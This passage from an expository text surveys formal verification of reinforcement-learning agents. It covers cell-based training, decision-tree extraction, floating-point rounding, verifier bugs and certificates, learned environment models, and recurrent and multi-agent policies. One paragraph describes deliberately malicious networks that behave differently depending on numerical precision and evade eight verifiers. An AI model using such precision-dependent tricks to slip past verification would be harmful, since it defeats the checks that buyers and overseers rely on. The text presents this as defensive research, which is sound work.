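Trainify does not check whether a failure is real before it splits a cell. The check would require the exact start state of the unsafe run, and the graph records only the start cell. Vinzent and colleagues put a lot of work into making this check for planning policies. In Trainify, a false alarm leads to an extra round of training, and Jin and colleagues argue that the smaller cells also improve the agent's performance.

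The loop may never end. Unlike the planning problems, these tasks have infinitely many states to separate, and more training may change the action in a cell that caused no problems before. If the loop does end, the proof is valid for the final agent, because the last check covers every property.

Halving a cell along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ smaller cells, so Trainify halves it only along the variables in the property. If the car fails to reach the hilltop from the cell in the example, Trainify splits the position at 0.1 and doesn't split the velocity. This keeps the number of cells down, but the variable that needs splitting may not be in the property. The cart-pole property includes only the cart's position and the pole's angle. Splitting the angle can't separate a pole that is falling from one that is swinging back, so the original cells have to be small enough along the angular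 velocity to separate them.

For larger systems, Trainify can also merge cells that differ only in variables the property doesn't mention. This is sound because merging only adds paths, but in mountain car it would put a car moving left in the same cell as a car moving right.

### Six control tasks

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six tasks. B1 and B2 are small benchmark systems in which the agent must steer to a target region, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. Where two rewards appear below, the second is for a larger network.

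| Task | Properties proved | Reward with Trainify | Reward with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | reaches the hilltop; moves fast enough near position 0.2 | −112, −110 | −116, −111 |
| Pendulum | stays within 90 degrees of upright | −131 | −133 |
| Cart-pole | cart and pole stay within limits for n steps | 500 | 500 |
| B1 | reaches the target; stays in the safe region | −120, −117 | −120, −118 |
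| B2 | reaches the target; stays in the safe region until then | −29, −27 | −26, −24 |
| Tora | stays within limits for n steps | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |

Trainify earned more reward in four of the ten comparisons, the same in four and less in two. Jin and colleagues attribute the differences to floating-point errors. That seems unlikely for B2, where Trainify earned over 10% less. The shortfall may be due to the coarse cells, or to chance differences between training runs, since each comparison used only one agent of each kind.

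All the Trainify agents satisfied their properties. For the ordinary agents, Jin and colleagues used Verisig 2.0, a tool that tracks sets of states through the network and the system's motion. It proved 8 of the 16 combinations of network and property. Six of the other eight involved a kind of property that Verisig 2.0 does not support, so this count understates what it can do with the properties it was built for. But in simulations, three of the ordinary agents did violate a property, one in cart-pole and two in B2.

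Checking time also grew less with network size when using the cell graph. When the network went from 16 to 200 neurons per layer, the time to check that the car reaches the hilltop rose from 27 to 29 seconds with Trainify and from 46 to 3,709 seconds with Verisig. Verisig was faster on B1 with the smaller network. Trainify's checking and training times are averages per round, so a proof that needs several rounds takes longer in total. Its training times per round were close to those of ordinary training in mountain car but about twice as long in Tora.

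### A linear rule in each cell

A single action per cell gives only crude control of a system that needs a smoothly varying force, and approximating that force closely enough may take many small cells. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (2023), Tian, Zhi and colleagues trained networks that assign each cell a linear rule instead of a single action.

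For two variables, the rule has the form a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂. The network picks b, c₁ and c₂ from the limits of the cell, and then applies the rule to the exact state. In one trained agent, the rule for the cell with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 2 was approximately

a = −0.295 − 1.902x₁ − 1.944x₂.

The action is about −0.68 at (0.1, 0.1) and −3.37 at (0.8, 0.8), so the cell has more than one action, but a verifier can still read off exactly what the agent does in it.

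Tian and colleagues started with one cell and added more until the agent reached a required reward. They did the same for agents with a constant action in each cell:

| Task | Cells with a linear rule | Cells with a constant action |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1 | 4 |
| B2 | 4 | 100 |
| Cart-pole | 16 | 254 |
| Quadrotor | 1 | 412 |

The quadrotor is a simulated drone with 12 state variables. With a single cell, its agent is one linear rule for each of its three control inputs, and the neural network only finds the coefficients during training. The result reflects how easy the task is for a linear controller as much as it reflects the method.

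To verify an agent, Tian and colleagues run the network once per cell to obtain the rules, then pass them to Flow\*, a tool for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. They prove that the agent with these rules has the same runs as the agent with the network. As with constant actions, they need to over-approximate only the motion.

This method verified all 26 test cases, compared with 20 for Polar and 9 for Verisig 2.0, both of which analysed ordinary networks. On a task with three state variables and a network with four layers of 200 neurons, it took 3.3 seconds, while Polar took 157 and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443. For the quadrotor, it covered 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while the other tools completed two steps before reaching the two-hour limit. These comparisons involve different agents for the same task. The proofs also cover a limited number of steps, unlike a completed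 search of a cell graph.

Rules in neighbouring cells can give different actions at the boundary. In the example agent, the action at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 is about −2.24, but just to the left of that point it is −2.07. The verifier has to apply both rules to a set of states that crosses the boundary, so its work can still grow if there are many cells. Tian and colleagues tested whether these jumps in the action made the agents more sensitive to noise, and found that the agents handled it about as well as ordinary networks.

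### One set of probabilities per cell

Training on cells also helps with policies that choose actions at random. Bacci and Parker had to give each action a range of probabilities in each block, but a network that receives only the cell as input returns the same probabilities for every state in it.

In the earlier example with a "steady" and a "leaning" block, these ranges gave a two-step failure bound of 0.20 from the steady block, although one particular run had only a 0.105 chance of failing. If an agent trained on these two blocks had that run's probabilities throughout each block, its bound would also be 0.105. In a real task, the verifier would still have to allow for several next cells after each action, but the probabilities of the actions would be exact.

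*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build a Markov decision process and calculate two kinds of upper bound on the probability of failure. It reuses sets of states based on the training cells to keep the model from growing too quickly. It reports tighter bounds over more steps, and with less computation, than the best previous method.

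The bounds still hold only up to a time limit, and Vinzent and colleagues note that the method assumes a deterministic environment. The method also requires a new agent, whereas Bacci and Parker can calculate their intervals for a network already trained in the usual way.

### Extracting a decision tree

Another way to get single-action blocks is to train an ordinary network and then replace it with a simpler policy. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy. Each path through the tree checks a series of conditions, such as x ≤ 5, and ends at a *leaf* with one action. If each condition compares one variable with a threshold, the states that reach a leaf form a box, which is a single-action block of the tree.

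A leaf of a decision tree trained to imitate a network can contain states where the network chooses different actions. For example, the ten-state agent's run from 0 visits 0, 2, 4 and 6. A tree trained on these four states might choose up if x ≤ 4.5 and down otherwise. This tree agrees with the network on all four states and on nine of the ten states overall, but at 5 the tree chooses down and the network chooses up.

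From 1, the tree goes to 3, then 5, and back to 1, so a verifier can prove it safe from both 0 and 1. The network instead goes from 5 to 7 and fails, so the proof's conclusion is false for the network despite the 90% match between the two. Tian and colleagues make the same objection to extracted trees in general, and conclude that results about such trees are only "probably approximately correct" for the original network.

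A proof about the tree also holds for the network if the two agree in every state that the agent can reach when the tree controls it, even if they differ elsewhere. Their runs are then identical, by induction on the number of steps. In the example, they agree at 0, 2, 4 and 6, so the proof for runs from 0 also holds for the network. For a continuous system, a verifier can use the methods for bounding scores over a box to check whether the network always picks the leaf's action in each leaf that the search reaches. A leaf that passes is a single-action block of the network too. The tree provides a good guess at a partition, but the verifier still has to do the computationally demanding analysis of the network.

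The alternative is to deploy the tree and discard the network, as Jain and colleagues did when they verified ensembles of trees for planning problems. The proof then covers the deployed agent, but the tree may perform worse than the network it imitates. Training on cells has a similar trade-off, except that the agent learns from its own rewards instead of copying another agent.

### Cells for acting and cells for proving

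An agent may need far fewer cells to act well than a verifier needs for a proof. In cart-pole, 254 cells with constant actions were enough to reach the required reward, while the completed search in *Learning on Abstract Domains* visited about 510,000. The two experiments used different versions of the task, but a large gap is still expected, because large cells add uncertainty to the graph at every step even if the agent acts well in them.

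The verifier can split a cell without splitting it for the agent, because both halves inherit the same action. This makes the graph more precise without changing the agent, so the agent does not need retraining. Trainify splits each cell for the verifier and the agent together, which gives the agent a chance to improve but also forces it to relearn when the only problem was a false alarm.

In both approaches, the number of cells grows with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, mountain car has 100 cells and the quadrotor has a trillion. A search doesn't have to visit them all, but the proof for the four cars, which had seven state variables, still reached the limit of 10 million. Zhang's *Abstraction-Based Training and Verification of Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* names high-dimensional systems as an open problem and suggests using more sophisticated shapes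 than boxes.

Besides making the graph smaller, larger cells help the agent pick the same action when a disturbance changes the state slightly, because the state often stays in the same cell. When Jin and colleagues added noise to the states, the rewards of the Trainify agents fell more slowly than those of ordinary agents, as long as the noise was fairly small. Near the edge of a cell, though, even a tiny disturbance can change the action.

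### Keeping the rounding step

The proof covers the network together with the step that replaces each state with its cell. If an engineer removes this step to get smoother control, the proof does not cover the resulting agent. A network trained on cells would still return an action if given the exact position as both the lower and the upper limit, but nobody has trained or verified it on cells of zero width.

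Trainify's cells have different sizes after refinement, so the deployed agent needs the final list of cells, not just the original grid. Tian and colleagues build the rounding into a layer of the network and keep that layer fixed during training, which makes the rounding harder to leave out. Further training would still require a new proof, because it could change the rule for any cell.

The verifier and the deployed agent must also treat cell boundaries the same way. *Learning on Abstract Domains* includes both limits in each cell, so a car at exactly 0.2 belongs to two cells, which may have different actions. Tian and colleagues include only the lower limit, so every state belongs to exactly one cell. If the agent's software rounds a state on a boundary differently from the verifier, the agent may take an action for which the graph has no edge.

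## What a sound proof leaves out of the deployed agent

A running agent can differ from the agent in the proof in more ways than a mismatch at a cell boundary. The proofs so far assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, that the environment does only what its model allows, and that the agent picks its action from the current state alone. All three assumptions may be false for a deployed agent.

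### Rounding inside the network

Computers usually store real numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after every operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. An agent's score for left is 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4, or exactly 101.6, and its score for right is 101, so it should pick left. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 four times, ends with 100 and picks right. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, rounds 101.6 up to 102 and picks left.

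Real computers keep more digits, so rounding normally changes an action only very close to a decision boundary. But one such state can make a proof false. The ten-state agent is safe when it starts in state 0 because it goes down at state 6. If rounding changed that choice to up, the agent would move to the unsafe state 8 along an edge missing from the graph. A controller that balances a pole by switching between left and right crosses such a boundary repeatedly.

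Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can invalidate the guarantees of a real verifier. They tested MIPVerify, an exact mixed-integer verifier, on image classifiers. For 32 images from each of two standard datasets, they looked for a slightly altered version that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had ruled this out. They ran each network with five common implementations on CPUs and GPUs and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including at least one for every implementation on each dataset. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, also a fast one, accounted for 32 of the 82.

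Jia and Rinard first adjusted the brightness of each image to bring it close to the limit of what MIPVerify could prove, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary inputs. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports similar violations for unaltered test images.

A safety margin for rounding error is valid only if someone has proved a limit on that error for the software and hardware in use. Jia and Rinard reject proving slightly more than necessary, such as verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming safety only up to 0.09999, because nothing guarantees that the margin is larger than the error. If the computed difference between two scores is always within η of the exact difference, a verifier can allow both actions wherever the exact difference lies between −η and η, as it does for undecided boxes.

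### The same network on different machines

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes *theoretical soundness*, which concerns the network in exact arithmetic, from *practical soundness*, which concerns every output the deployed network can produce. A verifier that calculates exactly is theoretically sound, but that does not make it practically sound if the deployed network rounds.

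To show how much a deployed network can differ from the one that was verified, researchers built image classifiers that work normally on some machines and fail on others. One classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. They tested eight verifiers, and each failed to detect the hidden behaviour reliably in at least two of the networks. These networks were designed to be malicious, so an ordinary trained agent is unlikely to change this drastically. The result matters most to a buyer who relies on a verifier to vet a network from an untrusted supplier.

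For two of the networks, the outcome also depended on how many images the computer processed at once. This matters for agents with one action per cell, which a verifier checks by running the network once per cell. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) used this method on the ACAS Xu networks and describes the results as immune to floating-point error if the verifier runs the network on the target implementation or an accurate simulation of it. To save time, a verifier might process thousands of cells in one batch, while the deployed agent processes one state at a time. The verifier and the agent may then round differently, so the verifier has to match the agent's batch size as well as its hardware and software. If the order of operations varies from run to run, even a perfect copy may not show every action the agent could take.

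Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verification to require strong assumptions about the machine. If the machine always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier can calculate valid bounds by following that order with the same precision and rounding rules.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes a change in how the competition judged borderline counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met a property's conditions only approximately, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organizers ran every counterexample on a fixed software version and required its input to meet the conditions exactly. If the output missed them by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but other tools were not penalized for proving the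 property. The organizers concede that borderline verdicts, though now reproducible, still depend on the implementation.

### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs, and a false proof may go unnoticed because nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides test cases with known answers. It uses 26 small networks trained to contain a total of 206 counterexamples that strong automated searches failed to find. Any verifier that reports a proof in one of these cases must contain an error.

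Three well-established verifiers have produced false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each produced up to ten, depending on their settings, and the 2023 version of Marabou produced 29. The 2024 version of Marabou and another verifier, PyRAT, produced none, but neither supports the transformer networks that caused 19 of the 2023 version's 29 errors.

Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to a library that both use. The library made an assumption about averaging layers that was false for some of the test networks, and its developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct if they share code. None of the verifiers gave a false proof for a fully connected ReLU network, the type that most of the agents in the earlier sections use, but the tests cannot rule out other errors.

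Competitions discourage false proofs by penalizing them. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150 points. But the penalty applies only if another tool finds a counterexample, and the hidden cases are designed to keep tools from finding one.

### Certificates that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To support the claim that no counterexample exists, a verifier can produce a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. The earlier example network picks left when d = h₁ − h₂ + 3 is at least 0, with h₁ = max(0, x + y) and h₂ = max(0, x − y). A certificate that it always picks left when x and y are between 0 and 4 could list the two cases from the exact solution, x ≥ y and x < y, with a short calculation for each. When x ≥ y, d = 2y + 3, so doubling both sides of y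 ≥ 0 and adding 3 gives d ≥ 3.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole box and that the arithmetic is right. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the cases.

Marabou can record such a tree of cases, but the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The verifier also has to turn off any shortcuts that its certificates can't describe. One such shortcut is to replace the network with a smaller one whose outputs cover all those of the original. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a certificate with two parts for this situation:

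1. a proof that the smaller network has the required property;
2. a proof that the original network must have the property if the smaller one does.

If the box in the example is restricted to x ≤ 2, a smaller network could replace h₂ with the interval from 0 to 2. Since h₁ is never negative, d is at least 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, which proves the first part. The second part holds because x − y is at most 2 in this restricted box, so h₂ stays within the interval. If a faulty verifier had used the interval from 0 to 1, the first part would still have passed, but the checker would have rejected the second.

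In Elboher and colleagues' version, the tool CORA merges neurons with similar ranges and uses intervals to account for the error this introduces. The method creates a certificate only after a verifier has proved the property for the smaller network. If the smaller network causes a false alarm, the method refines it and tries again. Elboher and colleagues expect the method to shorten certificates, but they present it as work in progress without an evaluation.

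Certificates can also cover whole runs. For the five-block proof of the ten-state agent, the certificate could list the reached blocks, {0, 2, 4} and {6}. Without repeating the search, a checker would confirm that the listed blocks contain the start state and no unsafe state, and that every move from a listed block ends in a listed block. For a neural policy, each block would also need a certificate for the actions the verifier ruled out there.

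A certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but it proves only the claim the verifier checked. If that claim assumes exact arithmetic, the proof still doesn't account for rounding errors in the deployed agent.

### A disturbance missing from the model

The environment model can also be wrong. Suppose the ten-state agent's up action occasionally slips and adds 1 instead of 2, but the engineer who wrote the model didn't know this. One slip at the start takes the agent from 0 to 1. It then goes to 3, 5 and the unsafe state 7 without further slips.

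The five-block proof relied on there being no edge from {0, 2, 4} to {1, 3, 5}. The slip creates that edge, so the proof no longer holds, even though the policy hasn't changed and the verifier worked correctly.

If the engineer suspects such a disturbance, they can add it to the model at its largest plausible size and repeat the search. Julian and Kochenderfer did this when they allowed an aircraft's acceleration to vary. The new proof holds only if the real disturbance stays within the assumed limit. Marzari and colleagues describe this as an open problem in their survey, because real environments have disturbances and change over time. They ask whether guarantees should apply to the policy, to one closed loop or to a whole set of possible environments.

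### Learned models with a bounded error

Another option is to learn the model from the agent's experience and measure how wrong it is. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) does this for agents in unknown, continuous environments. It also distils the agent's policy into a simpler one that a verifier can analyse together with the learned model. As with extracted decision trees, the guarantee applies to the distilled policy, so that is the policy to deploy.

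A simple case shows how a bound on the model's error can work. Suppose that the policy picks one action per block and that failure means entering an unsafe block. Let e(s) be the error of the model in state s, defined as the largest difference between the real and the predicted probability that the next block belongs to any given set of blocks. Let ē be the average of e(s) over the first k steps of the agent's real runs. Then

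|real failure probability − predicted failure probability| ≤ k × ē

for runs of k steps. To see why, imagine a real run and a run of the model that start in the same block. It is possible to match their random outcomes so that at each step they enter the same block except with probability e(s). The chance that they separate within k steps is at most the sum of these errors, and until they separate, either both have failed or neither has.

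In the slipping example, if each state has its own block and slips have probability 0.01, a model without slips has an error of at most 0.01 at each step. The model predicts that the agent never fails, so the real chance of failure within five steps is at most 0.05. It is actually about 0.03.

The bound grows with the length of the run and becomes useless once k × ē reaches 1. Applying a discount factor to later failures keeps the total finite, but the result is then a weighted failure probability that partly disregards them. With a factor of 0.99, the total is at most about 100 times the largest error per step.

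### What "with high probability" covers

The real probabilities in the environment are unknown, so the average error has to be estimated from samples. One way is to run the agent many times, pick one of the first k steps at random from each run, and note which block the agent enters next. The score for that step is 1 minus the probability the model gave that block. The expected score is never below ē, but it can be much higher. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin has an average error of 0 but scores 0.5 on every toss.

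With about 34,600 independent runs, the chance that the true average score exceeds the measured one by more than 0.01 is below 0.1%. If the measured average is 0.002, then ē is at most 0.012 with 99.9% confidence, and the real failure probability over ten steps is at most 0.12 above the predicted one. Reducing the margin from 0.01 to 0.001 would take 100 times as many runs.

"With high probability" therefore refers to the chance that the sample is representative, not to the agent being safe 99.9% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the deployed agent starts in the same situations as the agent in the sample, in the same proportions. Since ē is an average, the model can be completely wrong about a state that the agent rarely visits, which cannot happen with a block graph built from an exact environment model.

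Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez compare their method with variational MDPs, an earlier approach that also provides bounds but needs long training and careful tuning. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* reports that the new method distils policies up to 10 times faster and generally gives better abstractions. The distilled policies performed as well as the originals and sometimes better.

### Keeping the bound up to date

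An agent that continues to learn may move into situations that the samples do not cover. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that has trained mainly in one corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use it. The model can miss this danger even if its average error on the old data is tiny.

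Delgrange criticizes current error estimates as conservative and often static, and proposes updating them while the agent collects data. The agent would keep a separate estimate for each part of the environment, and the verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until it had enough data about it. When the estimated error is large, the agent could also shorten its planning horizon or collect more data.

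A related approach, *safe policy improvement*, keeps a set of models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one in every model. This works for small problems with finitely many states but requires a lot of data. According to Delgrange, recent theory extends the guarantee to deep reinforcement learning, but no practical algorithms yet use the learned model to choose actions. The proposal as a whole is a research agenda without experiments. Even if it succeeds, it can't certify the agent's first visit to a place for which the agent has no data.

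### When the action depends on the past

Action regions exist only if the current state determines the action. This can still be true of an agent that doesn't see the whole state, as long as each state always produces the same observation. If sensor noise can make one state produce several observations, a verifier has to account for every action they could cause. If the agent has memory, its action can also depend on past observations, so the current state may not determine it.

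Suppose a new agent in the ten-state system counts its upward moves, and after every three it goes down once and resets the count. From 0, it visits 2, 4 and 6 and then goes down to 2, just like the original agent. But when it reaches 6 again, it has made only two upward moves since the reset, so it goes up to the unsafe state 8. State 6 doesn't belong to a single action region, because the agent goes down on the first visit and up on the second.

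The solution is to partition pairs of state and memory. The pair (6, three moves) leads down and the pair (6, two moves) leads up. The induction argument works for pairs as it did for states. The aircraft verifiers did the same when they labelled each cell with the previous advisory.

This is easy if the memory has only a few possible values. But an agent with memory usually uses a *recurrent neural network*, which carries a list of real numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next. With 64 such numbers, splitting the range of each in half creates 2⁶⁴ boxes, about 18 billion billion, before the verifier has split the environment's states at all.

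Many combinations of environment state and hidden state never occur together, but it is hard to know which. Suppose the counting agent goes down after two upward moves instead of three. From 0, it repeats 0, 2, 4 forever and is safe. A verifier that allows any count in any state would also consider the agent at 4 with a count of zero, from where it would go up to 6 and then 8. The verifier would raise a false alarm, because the count at 4 is always two.

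Marzari and colleagues identify this as the central difficulty with recurrent policies. Standard methods include hidden states that no real history can produce, and finding exactly the unsafe ones is at least as hard as the counting problems for ordinary networks. Most existing work avoids the issue by *unrolling* the network, which means copying it once per step and treating the copies as one large network without memory. Mazouni and colleagues' review describes an early tool of this kind, RNSVerify (Akintunde and colleagues, 2019). It requires a linear environment model or a linear approximation of one, covers only a limited number of steps, and had trouble with larger problems. Other researchers replace the recurrent network with a controller that has finitely many memory values, which makes the pairs manageable again, but the number of abstract states can still grow exponentially with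 the size of the hidden state.

### Transformers and teams of agents

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, take the history itself as input instead of summarizing it in a hidden state. Marzari and colleagues point out in their survey that this history varies in length and that transformers use operations that don't split into linear pieces as ReLU neurons do. Existing abstractions handle both poorly. If the agent sees only a fixed number of past observations, a verifier can in principle include them all in the state, but in the ten-state system, an agent that sees the last four states already has up to 10,000 possible inputs.

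With several agents, each one's next situation also depends on what the others do. The survey says a cooperative team violates a rule if at least one agent, with a memory it could actually have, takes an action that breaks the rule. A verifier can then check the agents separately and in parallel. Marzari and colleagues leave open when these checks are enough to ensure that the whole team is safe.

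Separate proofs about each agent are not always enough when agents interact. For example, two robots might each follow a rule to enter a doorway only when it is empty. If they arrive together, both see an empty doorway, enter and collide, though each has obeyed its rule. To rule this out, each block of states has to describe both robots together. If one robot needs 1,000 blocks, two need up to a million and three up to a billion. If the other robots are opponents whose policies are unknown, the graph also needs edges for every action they might take.
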